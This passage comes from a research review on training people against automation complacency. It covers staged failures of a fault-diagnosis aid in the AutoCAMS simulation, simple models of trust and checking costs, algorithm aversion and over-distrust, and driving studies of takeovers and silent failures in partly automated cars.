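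If meeting a failure works because trainees learn from being caught out, those who fell for the staged failure should benefit more than those who caught it. Researchers could look for this in existing data, although the comparison would be skewed because the trainees who fell for it were probably less careful to begin with.

### Which explanation fits best?

A combination of trust and habit fits the results best. The failure lowers trust, low trust leads people to check everything for a while, and the checking becomes a habit that continues after trust recovers. Neither trust nor habit alone explains both why people started to check more after a single failure and why checking stayed high when trust recovered. Some skill in recognising a contradiction probably also helps people catch the next failure. Expectation looks like the weakest explanation, since people can expect an aid to fail and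 follow it anyway, though Bowden and colleagues show that a specific warning can help.

To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give every trainee the same warning and then give different groups only one of the possible ingredients:

| Extra training | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The experimenter says that one diagnosis in 20 is wrong | Expectation |
| AFIRA gives one wrong diagnosis, and the trainee learns this afterwards but not which readings contradicted it | Trust |
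| AFIRA is always right, but for ten faults the software accepts no repair order until the trainee has opened every needed reading | Habit |
| The trainee watches a recording of a different aid giving a false diagnosis, and the experimenter points out the contradictory readings | Skill |

The design would also need an information-only group and a group with ordinary failure practice. If skill is what matters, the group that watched the recording should catch more false diagnoses but might not open more readings, so the experimenter would have to measure both.

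With about 25 people in each of the six groups, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in checking as large as the one in the 2012 experiment. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 100 people per group, and detecting differences in commission errors would take even more.

The test session should also be much longer than two hours, because the trust and habit explanations imply different behaviour after several hundred correct diagnoses. If the group that saw AFIRA fail checks more because it trusts AFIRA less, it should slowly come to check as little as everyone else. The experimenter could also move the readings to new places on the screen partway through, which would disrupt a habit of clicking in certain spots without giving anyone a reason to trust AFIRA more.

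## How many failures are needed, and when should they come?

One false diagnosis was enough to keep students checking more carefully for two hours, but the core experiments don't show whether five would have worked better. They used very different amounts of failure:

| Experiment | People | Failures they met | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding experiment | 24 | Rare false diagnoses | In training | More checking of diagnoses; too few errors to judge |
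| Companion experiment | 23 | Two misses in ten faults | In training | 2 of 11 overlooked the first miss in the test, against 8 of 10; no extra checking of diagnoses |
| Second experiment of 2012 | 88 | One false diagnosis | First fault of the work session | Slightly more checking for two hours; 2 of 44 followed the last false diagnosis, against 9 of 44 |
| 45-person experiment | 45 | An aid prone to misses or to false diagnoses, for three and a half hours | In training, a week before the test | People who trained with misses readily followed a false diagnosis |
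| 40-person experiment | 40 | Automation that was wrong half the time, for three hours | In training | Little effect on complacency |

None of the experiments in the table varied the number of failures while holding everything else equal. They also differed from one another in the kind of failure, the delay before the test and what the researchers measured. The table therefore doesn't show that fewer failures work better, and the question of how many are needed is unanswered.

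The closest thing to a comparison of different numbers of failures is an unplanned one in the companion experiment. Before AFIRA's second miss in the test, people who had practised with misses had already met three, while the information-only group had met one. The two groups overlooked the second miss about equally often, but they were so small that the true difference could be as large as about 35 percentage points in either direction.

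Adding failures also makes the aid look less reliable, which makes it even harder to tell how many are needed. If the aid fails on two of ten faults, the trainee sees it get 80% right. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, the aid failed once, which was one fault in six for students who worked for half an hour and one in 21 for those who worked for two hours. A trainer who wanted to stage two failures but keep the aid right 95% of the time would need 40 faults. At the companion experiment's training pace of one fault every six minutes, that would take four hours, compared with one hour for ten faults.

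### What would a second failure add?

The trust rule from the previous section, with a = 0.04 and b = 0.3 as before, gives a rough idea. If an operator's trust starts at 0.8 and she meets k failures in a row, the number of correct diagnoses that bring her back to 0.8 is

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{0.2}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.7^{k}}\right)}{\ln 0.96}$$

| Failures in a row | Trust afterwards | Correct diagnoses needed to return to 0.8 |
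|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 28 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 32 |

The first failure keeps the user's trust below its starting level of 0.8 for 20 diagnoses, the second adds eight and the third adds four. Even if trust fell to zero, 40 correct diagnoses would restore it. Spacing out two failures has more effect than adding a third. If the second failure comes after trust has recovered from the first, trust stays below 0.8 for a total of about 40 diagnoses instead of 28.

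These numbers depend on values chosen for illustration, and the rule describes trust, which recovered faster than checking declined. The rule probably also overstates the effect of the second failure, because the students' trust fell less the second time. Still, failures have diminishing returns under any rule in which each one removes a share of the remaining trust. That is a reason to spread a few failures over several sessions before adding more to any one session.

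### Is the first failure special?

If the first-failure effect is real, most of the benefit of failure practice should come from the first failure, and the trainer's main job is to make sure it happens in training.

Wrong advice does harm. *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared people who made military decisions with several kinds of aid and without one. According to Manzey and colleagues, accurate advice improved performance, but people with inaccurate advice made less accurate decisions than people with no aid. Accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one specific decision as the best.

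An average over many failures can hide a first-failure effect. Suppose eight people in ten follow the first wrong recommendation they get, and two in ten follow each of the next three. The average error rate is 35%, which is far below the rate for the first failure and above the rate for the others. To see the effect, researchers have to analyse the first failure separately, which leaves only one observation per person.

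In AutoCAMS, the clearest sign of the effect is that the information-only group in the companion experiment overlooked the first miss far more often than the second. Trust ratings also fell more after the first failure than after the second, and they probably understate the difference. Reichenbach and colleagues collected the last rating soon after the second failure, but after the early failure they did not ask the students to rate their trust again until AFIRA had given five correct diagnoses, by which time some trust had presumably returned.

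Other researchers have looked for the effect and not found it. The usual example is Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000), who studied pilots using displays that predict the paths of nearby aircraft. Differences in what people expected may explain the mixed results. Someone who expects a display to be wrong occasionally has less to learn from its first mistake than someone who has come to treat it as perfect. If so, the effect should be strongest with very reliable aids, which give operators the fewest chances to learn on the job.

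### Early failures and late ones

There are arguments for staging a failure early and for staging it late. If a fixed mindset forms when people first use a device, as Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh believed, the failure should come before that happens. But a failure on the very first trial may not surprise trainees, because they don't yet trust the aid and may assume the fault is a temporary problem with a new device.

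The 2012 experiment fell between these extremes, because the students had already come to trust AFIRA during practice when it failed on the first fault of the session. The experiment shows that a failure at that point can work, but not that the timing was a good choice, because no group met the same failure later in the session.

*Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) directly compared early and late failures, though it measured their effect on trust and not on checking. People operated a robot that could also drive itself, and its reliability dropped at different points in a run. They rated their trust repeatedly during the run and again at the end. Early drops lowered trust over the whole run more than late ones did, but the ratings at the end did not show this. Trust was also slow to change. When the robot showed how confident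 it was, people changed how they shared the driving with it, independently of how much they trusted it.

This supports early failures if the aim is a lasting effect on trust, although a large loss of trust may be unwelcome if the aid is good. It also means that a trainer who gives a questionnaire at the end of a course could easily conclude, wrongly, that an early failure had no lasting effect.

In the companion experiment, the effect lasted throughout the first nine faults of the test session, a little over an hour. During that time, the people who had practised with misses looked at more data between alarms than the other group. Bahner and colleagues found no significant decline and no sign that the gap between the groups was closing, but with 23 people they could have detected only a steep decline.

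A failure late in training has the advantage of coming closer to the start of real work, while an early one leaves time for correct diagnoses afterwards, which could show the trainee that the aid is still worth using. An experiment in the AutoCAMS simulation could compare the two by giving the same false diagnosis for either the second or the ninth of ten training faults, but none of the core experiments did so.

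### Failures that people see coming

Pilots practise emergencies regularly, and their training shows what can go wrong when the practice is predictable. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 active airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator on events they had all practised, such as a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The events came either as they did in training or unexpectedly.

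The pilots responded promptly and similarly when the event followed the familiar script, but when it came unexpectedly they were slower and their responses varied widely. Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots were learning the test as much as the skill. An unexpected emergency is harder for anyone, so some of the difference would remain whatever the training. Still, the findings show that a trainer can learn little from a good result in a predictable exercise.

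Landman and colleagues (2018) tested unpredictable and varied practice in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Twenty pilots learned to deal with control problems in a simulated aircraft of a largely unfamiliar type. Ten practised the failures in a predictable way with little variation, while the other ten practised the same failures in an unpredictable order and in varied circumstances. All twenty then had to apply what they had learned in a surprise scenario.

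The pilots with unpredictable practice took longer to identify the failures during training, but they understood and handled the surprise scenario better. The groups did not differ significantly in two control tests, which checked for differences in familiarity with the controls and habituation to surprise. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The pattern of slower identification in training and better performance afterwards matches the research on error management training.

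Neither experiment involved an aid that gives wrong advice, and the pilots were learning how to respond to a problem that was already obvious. In failure practice, trainees mostly have to notice the problem, so predictability should matter even more. If they learn that the false diagnosis always comes in the last exercise before lunch, they can check carefully in that exercise and relax in the others.

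Manzey and colleagues guarded against this by hiding when the session would end. A trainer could place failures at random, but if chance also decides whether they occur, some trainees may meet none. If AFIRA has a 20% chance of misdiagnosing each of ten faults, the average trainee meets two false diagnoses, but about one trainee in nine meets none. At a realistic rate of one in 1,000, 99 trainees in 100 would meet none. The trainer therefore has to guarantee at least one failure and vary when it comes. The total should vary too, since a trainee who knows there are always two can stop checking after the second.

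### A failure that nobody notices

A trainee learns nothing from a failure she never discovers, so she may learn from far fewer failures than the training plan contains.

A trainee who follows a false diagnosis in AutoCAMS soon finds out that it was wrong, because the alarm stays red. She then has to find the real cause by hand, which means checking the readings she skipped.

Misses are harder to stage, because the trainee may get no sign that the automation failed. If each trainee had a one-in-three chance of noticing any given miss, roughly the rate in the constant-reliability group of the 1993 gauge experiment, 44% of trainees would overlook both of two staged misses, and 13% would overlook all of five. In practice these percentages would be higher, because the same inattentive people would tend to overlook every miss. Without feedback, the trainees who learned from staged misses would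 mainly be those who were already watching.

Bahner and colleagues gave feedback after each 20-minute unit, so a trainee who hadn't noticed that AFIRA had missed a fault would find out, but possibly many minutes later. By then the history graph, which covers only the last four minutes, might no longer show how the fault had affected the readings. She could learn that AFIRA had missed a fault without seeing what a missed fault looks like.

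Giving feedback straight after each failure, with a replay of the readings, would fix this. But it would interrupt the side tasks that make people neglect to check the aid, so the trainee might practise under easier conditions than those on the job. A compromise would be to finish each exercise and then replay the few minutes around the failure.

The number of failures needed may also depend on feedback. Two misses that every trainee is told about may protect better against complacency than ten that most overlook, as the dozen failures in Skitka's first experiment seem to show. An experiment that varied the number of failures would have to record how many each trainee noticed, because otherwise its results would reflect the trainees' attention as much as the effect of the failures.

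### Planning a training session

For an aid like AFIRA, the evidence supports staging at least one false diagnosis after the trainee has seen the aid work, and giving her a clear signal if she follows that diagnosis. The students in the 2012 experiment went through something close to this. If the aid can also miss faults, the companion experiment supports adding two misses to a session of about an hour and recording what the trainee detected.

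The evidence for making failures unpredictable is weaker, since it comes from 38 pilots doing a different kind of task, but varying the timing of failures takes almost no extra effort. The suggestion to space them over several sessions is a guess based on how trust seems to behave.

The evidence does not show that one failure is enough for everyone, or that a trainee who catches the staged failure needs no more practice. Two of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure still followed the next false diagnosis. The evidence also does not justify adding failures until trainees stop making errors, because a trainee who has seen an aid fail in half of her exercises may catch every mistake by rejecting most of its recommendations.

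## Does failure practice make people distrust a good aid?

Failure practice lowers people's trust in an aid for a while and makes them check it more. The experiments don't show whether it also makes them reject correct advice, which would be the most serious side effect. A trainee who rejected every diagnosis would never make a commission error, so a fall in those errors doesn't prove that she has learned to tell good advice from bad.

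Over-distrust means relying on an aid less than its reliability justifies. A lower trust score for AFIRA on a questionnaire does no harm unless the operator also acts differently. She may check more readings before accepting a diagnosis, which takes time but is worthwhile if checks are quick and mistakes are serious. Overruling a correct diagnosis is the only clear loss, because she rejects a right answer and may replace it with a wrong one.

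Trust ratings are a poor guide to what people do. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude that affects reliance, and an attitude can shift without much change in behaviour. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, note that people's stated trust doesn't always correlate strongly with their willingness to act on an aid's alarms.

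### Why people might give up on a good aid

The worry goes back to experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant, where people could leave the controllers on automatic or run them by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four of them. Lee did the research under Neville Moray, and they published articles on it in 1992 and 1994.

In the first experiment, both brief and continuous faults affected people's trust over several trials. In the second, people's use of automatic control depended on how much they trusted it and how confident they were of doing the job by hand. A statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's leaning towards automatic or manual control explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in how they used the three automatic controllers. The third experiment found the same pattern with different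 faults. In the fourth, people monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it.

Distrust therefore showed up both as more checking and as switching to manual control. Muir and Moray also found that operators of a simulated process rejected automation they distrusted in favour of manual control. Switching is a mistake if the automation is still the better choice.

The AutoCAMS trainees had spent hours diagnosing faults by hand before they first used AFIRA, so they had reason to feel capable without it. A trainee who then catches AFIRA in a mistake may trust it less and herself more, the combination that led Lee's operators to switch off the automation. This is only a possibility, because nobody measured self-confidence in the core experiments.

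Faults don't always do so much damage to trust. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, a different Lee (2020) repeated Muir and Moray's experiment on a newly programmed plant with 12 male students, and later with engineering students. Failures had relatively small effects on trust in these process-control tasks, and trust recovered once the machine worked without error again.

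Dzindolet and colleagues found stronger effects in 2003. Students used an automated detector to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they considered the detector trustworthy, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable detector, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the detector was not reliable enough to justify it.

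Trust also depends on the kind of mistake an aid makes. In 2006 Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson had people search for targets with an aid that, for some of them, erred only on difficult trials. For others, it also missed or wrongly reported targets that were easy to see. People who saw the easy mistakes trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. People seem to reason that an aid that gets an easy case wrong can't be much good on a hard one. That may be false for a machine, because the cases that are easy for a detector can be quite different from those that are easy for a person.

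Trainees will notice an obvious false diagnosis, but it may also reduce their trust in the aid. A subtle one damages trust less, but many trainees will miss it. One way around this is to stage a subtle failure and replay it afterwards, as with staged misses.

The best-known evidence that people overreact to an algorithm's mistakes comes from forecasting. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported five experiments in which people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster, and earned more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. In some, they were predicting how well business students would do, based on their applications. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

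Prahl and Van Swol's 2017 study partly supports this finding. After bad advice, people reduced their reliance on a computer's advice more than on a person's. But Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that people often gave the same advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm rather than a person. General distrust of algorithms therefore can't explain Dietvorst's result, but seeing errors probably does. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

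People in these experiments had no quick way to check a particular piece of advice. A forecaster can't look up next year's grades, and a student who is unsure about a soldier can only look at the same slide for longer. If they doubted the aid, their only option was to ignore it. An AutoCAMS operator who doubts AFIRA can check its advice by opening three readings, which is probably the best reason to expect failure practice in AutoCAMS to cause less over-distrust than the failures in these studies did. This reason doesn't apply to aids whose advice people can't easily check, and for those aids failure practice may do more harm than good.

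### What the failure-practice experiments measured

The second experiment in Manzey and colleagues' 2012 paper came closest to measuring over-distrust. The students' trust in AFIRA fell after the early failure and recovered slowly, and they kept opening slightly more of the readings they needed. Neither result shows that they relied on AFIRA too little. No score on a ten-point trust scale is the correct one for an aid that was right 20 times out of 21, so their scores can't be called too low.

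Participants' estimates of AFIRA's reliability would have been more useful than their trust ratings, because estimates can be compared with its actual reliability. The questionnaire asked for these estimates, but Reichenbach and colleagues report only the trust ratings.

The researchers don't report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis either. The simulation must have recorded this, since they timed how long students took to confirm or veto each one. Across the four groups, AFIRA gave 1,100 correct diagnoses, half of them to students who had seen it fail at the start. The comparison of commission errors used only 88 false diagnoses, one for each student. If the logs still exist, counting the vetoes of correct diagnoses would measure over-distrust far more precisely than the experiment measured commission errors.

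Both groups took about equally long over their checks, but that doesn't settle whether failure practice makes people distrust a good aid. Timing stopped when a student rejected a diagnosis, before she looked for another, so it left out most of the time that a needless rejection would add.

In the first experiment in the same paper, students who used AFIRA sent the correct repair order at the first attempt for about 100% of the faults it diagnosed correctly, compared with 91% for students without an aid over the same blocks. None of these students had seen AFIRA fail. Failure practice couldn't have improved their use of its correct advice, and the experiment had no group that could show whether it would have made it worse.

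In the companion experiment, Bahner and colleagues counted clicks, omission errors and commission errors, but collected no trust ratings and didn't count rejections of correct advice. Their results still offer some indirect evidence that practice with misses probably didn't make people distrust the diagnoses too much. People who had practised with misses followed the false diagnosis about as often as the information-only group. If the misses had made them reject AFIRA's diagnoses wholesale, fewer of them should have followed it.

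That reasoning can't rule out distrust caused by practice with false diagnoses, because such practice is meant to make people reject more of them. The summary of the founding experiment covers checking and commission errors. In the 45-person experiment, the groups' trust differed after training but not by the end of the test, which is reassuring only about the trust people reported.

The gauge experiments suggest that watchfulness may also lead people to intervene unnecessarily. In Singh, Singh and Saha's study, people whose automation varied in reliability caught more of its failures but also raised more false alarms, meaning they stepped in when the automation had missed nothing. This is roughly equivalent to overruling AFIRA when it is right.

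### How much checking is right?

To judge whether extra checking helps or harms, we need some idea of how much checking is right. In 2000 Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers had called people complacent without working this out. An operator with several jobs can't watch everything all the time, so even one who divides her attention as well as possible will miss some failures. They suggested comparing people with that best possible strategy, which they called "eutactic". Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, quotes them in *Complacency* as warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

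Manzey and colleagues used the idea to decide which readings an operator needed for each diagnosis. Their analysis didn't cover whether every diagnosis was worth checking in the first place. A simple rule can. If p is the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, C is the cost of acting on a wrong one and k is the cost of a check, the operator should check when

$$p \times C > k$$

Suppose a wrong repair wastes 30 minutes and a check takes 20 seconds. If the aid is wrong once in 100 diagnoses, a check saves an average of 18 seconds (1% of 30 minutes), slightly less than it takes. If the aid is wrong once in 20, a check saves an average of 90 seconds.

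| Chance that the diagnosis is wrong | Average time saved by a check | Gain or loss after the 20 seconds it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 90 seconds | Gain of 70 seconds |
| 1 in 90 | 20 seconds | None |
| 1 in 100 | 18 seconds | Loss of 2 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 seconds | Loss of about 18 seconds |

The rule assumes that a check always reveals the mistake, but many students in the 2012 paper opened every necessary reading and still followed the false diagnosis. If a check catches only 80% of mistakes, it saves 20% less, and the break-even point moves from 1 in 90 to 1 in 72.

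How much harm a mistake would do usually matters more than the exact error rate. If a wrong repair stops a plant for ten hours, a 20-second check is worthwhile even if the aid is wrong only once in 1,800 diagnoses. If someone could die, the check is worthwhile at almost any error rate. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A track team had walked back along the line without first having trains stopped and had come to no harm, and after lunch they assumed they could do it again. They could learn very little from one safe walk about a danger that is rare but fatal.

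By the same rule, the AutoCAMS students may have checked too much. In the first 2012 experiment, those with the most automated version of AFIRA took about 21 seconds on average from the alarm to the repair order, so checking a diagnosis can't have taken much longer than 20. A wrong repair order wastes 60 seconds on the failed repair, plus the time to find the real cause. If finding the cause takes another minute, checking saves time only if AFIRA is wrong more than once in six diagnoses, and it was wrong once in 19. Yet the students opened more than 90% of the readings they needed to check its diagnoses.

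The students had reason to check, since the experimenters had told them to do so every time and, in the story, they were looking after a spacecraft's air supply. But the extra checks by those who had seen an early failure were an improvement only if a wrong repair would have been much worse than a two-minute delay.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* offers a more elaborate model of the gauge experiments, assigning penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In this model the best way to sample the displays is the same however reliable the automation is, whereas under the simple rule people should check a less reliable aid more often. The answer evidently depends on which penalties a model includes. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, people with constant, highly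 reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them worse.

### Training with more failures than the job will bring

Trainers usually have to stage failures far more often than they happen at work, because practice at a realistic rate would take too long. The aid therefore looks much less reliable than it is, and trainees who believe what they saw in practice will check it too much.

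To estimate the time lost to unnecessary checks, take an operator who has seen two false diagnoses in ten and adds each new diagnosis to that record. With the figures from the example above, she should stop checking when the share of false diagnoses in her record falls below 1 in 90. If the aid is wrong once in 100 diagnoses, she reaches that point after about 1,700 diagnoses, or 170 working days at ten a day. Each unnecessary check takes, on average, only two seconds more than it saves, so she loses 57 minutes in total. If the aid is wrong once in 1,000 diagnoses, each check wastes about 18 seconds on average, but she reaches that point after about 187 diagnoses, so the total is again 57 minutes.

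This is a small loss for training that might prevent one or two 30-minute mistakes. Real people don't weigh an aid's successes and failures evenly. The students in Strickland and colleagues' reanalysis changed their estimates much faster than this operator would, so their over-checking should end sooner. But if checking becomes a habit that no longer depends on what the operator believes, she may never stop over-checking. With an aid that is wrong once in 1,000, she would then waste about three minutes a day, or 11 hours over a working year of 220 days.

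Abandoning the aid would waste far more time than checking it. Suppose an operator stops using an aid that is right 99% of the time and diagnoses faults by hand, with the 91% accuracy of the students who had no aid. In 100 faults she would make nine mistakes instead of one. At 30 minutes each, the eight extra mistakes would waste four hours, while checking all 100 of the aid's diagnoses would take about three minutes. A trainer should therefore worry much less about a trainee who checks everything than about one who has stopped using the aid.

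Trainers could try to remedy any resulting distrust by telling trainees afterwards that the failures were staged and showing them the aid's real record. Trainees would probably take notice, as people did when Bowden and colleagues gave them instructions, but none of the core experiments tried this after failure practice.

The remedy could also make trainees trust the aid too much. Dzindolet and colleagues' students relied more on the detector once they knew why it made mistakes, even when they shouldn't have. A trainee who hears that AFIRA's mistakes were staged might conclude that the real AFIRA doesn't make any, which would leave her no better protected against complacency than the information-only group. It would be safer to tell her that the staged mistakes were copies of real ones, if that is true, and how rarely the real ones happen.

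The figure must also match the decision she has to make. Huegli and colleagues simulated a detector that marks possible explosives in X-ray images of cabin bags. It classified 91% of the images correctly, but during the test it raised 48 correct alarms and 32 wrong ones, so only 60% of its alarms were correct. A screener who knew only the 91% figure would expect alarms to be correct far more often than they were.

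Huegli and colleagues gave people an accurate picture of the aid in another way. Before the test, the screeners practised on 66 images, with feedback after each one, using a detector that was as reliable as the one in the test and made the same kinds of error. This suits a job in which each decision takes 15 seconds at most and alarms are often wrong, but it wouldn't work for an aid that hardly ever fails. The experiment had no group with a different kind of practice, so it doesn't show how much the matching helped.

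A new aid may have no record worth showing. An aid that has been right 300 times in a row could still be wrong once in 100 diagnoses, since an aid with that error rate would have such a run about 5% of the time. In the example, this leaves the operator unsure whether checking is worth the time. If a mistake would lose her more than 30 minutes, she should keep checking until the record is much longer.

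Even an aid with a long record should still be checked sometimes, because it can get worse, for example when a sensor ages or the plant changes. If nobody checks its diagnoses, people may find out only when a repair goes wrong. A sensible instruction after failure practice would be to check every diagnosis where a wrong repair could hurt someone or stop the plant, and a random one in ten of the others. With ten diagnoses a day, the random checks would take about 20 seconds a day.

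## Does it help drivers of partly automated cars?

Practising with the limits of a car's automation seems to help drivers handle the first problem they meet, and in one comparison it also helped with a failure that came without warning. It is unclear how long the benefit lasts, because in these studies the drivers who had practised didn't go through a long trouble-free period before the test.

In a car with partial automation, known as Level 2, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may stop watching in certain conditions but must take over when the car prompts her. Adaptive cruise control only holds a set speed and a set distance to the vehicle ahead, while the driver steers.

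These systems all act without giving the driver a recommendation to accept or reject. Her main risk is an omission error, such as failing to brake because the car didn't. Driving studies therefore provide more evidence about misses than about false diagnoses.

A car can reach its limits in two ways. In an announced takeover, a sound and a message alert the driver to take control within a few seconds. This is like an aid that obviously gives no advice. In a silent failure, which is like an aid that is wrong without any sign of it, the dashboard still shows the automation as active while the car drives towards something it hasn't detected.

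In a series of test-track experiments, a notable number of drivers who had been supervising highly reliable automation hit an object in their path. When a more automated system prompted drivers to take over before the same event, nobody crashed. Success at announced takeovers is therefore weak evidence of how drivers would cope with silent failures.

### Practising before the first takeover

In a driving-simulator experiment on Level 3 automation, one group had no preparation for takeover requests, one read or heard a description of them, one experienced a request, and one had both the description and the experience. All four groups then faced two takeover situations.

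Preparation helped more in the first takeover than in the second. The unprepared drivers had evidently learned from the first takeover much of what the prepared drivers already knew, as Bahner and colleagues' information-only group did from the first fault that the aid missed. The early benefit still matters, because a driver's first takeover may be fatal.

Preparation lowered drivers' initial trust in the system, and its reliable driving then raised trust in all four groups. Drivers with no preparation trusted it most, both before and after using it.

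The researchers also noticed that most earlier experiments had let participants practise takeovers before the test, which could hide how badly an unprepared driver handles the first one. Those results may therefore be a poor guide to what buyers of new cars will do, because most drivers say they learn about these systems by trial and error, from a brochure or from the owner's manual, and only a minority get any instruction from the dealer.

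Better instruction may not be enough. In a recent Japanese experiment, 55 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation supervised it on a simulated motorway for 15 minutes. Beforehand, 20 received minimal instructions, 15 learned what the system could do and how it worked, and 20 learned about its limits. The drivers who learned about its limits took over more slowly than those who learned about its abilities, though the researchers had expected them to be the fastest group. The drivers who learned about its abilities were not significantly faster than those with minimal instructions. Trust rose during the drive in every group.

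The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from knowing the limits. But it adds to the evidence that a description of the automation has little influence on trust once people have watched it work well.

Training with the system itself looks more promising. Krampell, Solís-Marcos and Hjälmdahl (2019), in *Driving automation state-of-mind*, developed a trial programme that introduced drivers to a partly automated car, and compared trained with untrained drivers in a simulator. The trained drivers understood the system better, judging by both their own reports and their behaviour. They also said they were significantly more inclined to take back control in a critical situation, but this was only self-reported, and a driver who intends to step in may still do so too late.

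### Hearing about a limit, or running into it

Matthias Beggiato's PhD thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the most direct comparison between drivers who knew a system's limits and drivers who discovered them. In the simulator experiment, 51 participants in three matched groups of 17 drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks. All of them used the same adaptive cruise control, and the groups differed only in the description of it they got beforehand.

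Throughout each drive, people could work on a visual side task. Beggiato counted how many they completed, because a driver who expects trouble should leave the side task alone for a while.

| Description before the first drive | Trust over the three drives | Attention to the system's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Rose steadily | Drivers put the side task aside when a limit came up |
| Idealised, with the problems left out | Fell steadily and did not recover | Drivers did so only after meeting the limit once |
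| Included problems that never occurred | Started lower, then rose | Drivers were already less alert to these problems in the second drive |

The drivers given the idealised description had something like failure practice without the warning. Meeting a limit once taught them to watch for it on later drives, but they lost a good deal of trust in the system. The accurately informed drivers met the same problems, watched for them from the start and came to trust the system more.

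This result is more favourable to warnings than the AutoCAMS results were, probably because the accurate description named particular situations in which the system would fail, and drivers could see those situations coming. Bowden and colleagues' air traffic instructions also told people when to be careful, but the general warning in AutoCAMS did not.

The experiment is also the closest this literature comes to a test over several weeks, but the drivers met the system's limits again on each drive, which refreshed the lesson. They also drove the same road each time, so a driver who put the side task aside before a certain stretch of motorway may have learned where the system had trouble but not why.

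Drivers in the third group had been warned to expect certain problems, didn't meet any, and had largely stopped allowing for them by the second drive. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues report the same effect on real roads in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*. Fifteen drivers read the manual for an adaptive cruise control system and then drove the same route with it ten times in two months. Their trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours, and they tended to forget the limits they hadn't met.

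Beggiato recommends reminding drivers of the system's limits from time to time, for instance on the car's display. One design for a digital in-car tutor brings up a rare problem while the driver is in a similar but more common situation. Similarly, when a valve leaks, an employer could remind operators how their diagnostic aid once misdiagnosed a leak in another valve.

Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, also found that takeovers and malfunctions lowered drivers' trust only temporarily, and that information given beforehand prevented the drop. A trainer worried about causing too much distrust could therefore explain the failure before staging it, though drivers would then be less surprised by it.

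Experience with a system doesn't guarantee that a driver understands it. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) put 26 drivers, some of them regular users of adaptive cruise control, in a situation where it failed. Among the regular users, understanding of the system affected their reactions, but trust in it did not. The sample may have been too small to detect an effect of trust, which a test-track experiment with 76 drivers did find.

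### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Drivers can still crash even if they know the automation's limits or are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise highly reliable automation on a test track. The car appeared to drive itself, but a hidden person controlled it. After 30 trouble-free minutes, the vehicle ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary object that the automation did not react to.

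Twenty-one of 76 drivers (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 39%) hit the object despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and reminders to supervise it. The drivers who crashed were looking at the object.

Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers most need to understand that they have to act, and that looking at the threat or holding the wheel is no substitute for this. The drivers presumably expected the car to brake or steer, as it had done faultlessly for half an hour, and realised too late that it wouldn't. Their mistake resembles that of the AutoCAMS students who opened every reading and still followed AFIRA, though the students had minutes rather than seconds to change their minds.

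Further analysis supports this explanation. Ljung Aust (2020), in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, sorted the 55 drivers who avoided the object and the 21 who hit it by how much they trusted the automation on a seven-point scale. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, found that high trust and crashing were both associated with late responses. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel responded no faster than those who didn't.

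Trust may not be the cause, since people who readily trust a car may differ from others in many ways. The drivers may also have rated their trust after the event, when they knew how it had ended.

The result sets a limit on what instruction can do, but it doesn't show that failure practice is ineffective, because none of the 76 drivers had previously seen the car ignore an obstacle. A driver who had seen this once might take responsibility for the next obstacle and brake immediately. The AutoCAMS results suggest that experiencing a failure helps partly by teaching people what one looks like. If so, practice with failures could help the drivers who look at the object and wait.

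The experiment has no group that practised with automation failures, so it cannot show whether practice reduces crashes. A study comparing drivers with and without practice would need about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the crash rate from 28% to 14%.

### A barrier at the end of the fifth drive

Two recent simulator studies in Munich came closer to testing the effect of practice. In both, people drove a Level 2 car on an urban commuting route for 25 minutes on each of five days, with a break of a day or two between drives. A camera tracked their gaze, and the car warned them if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds.

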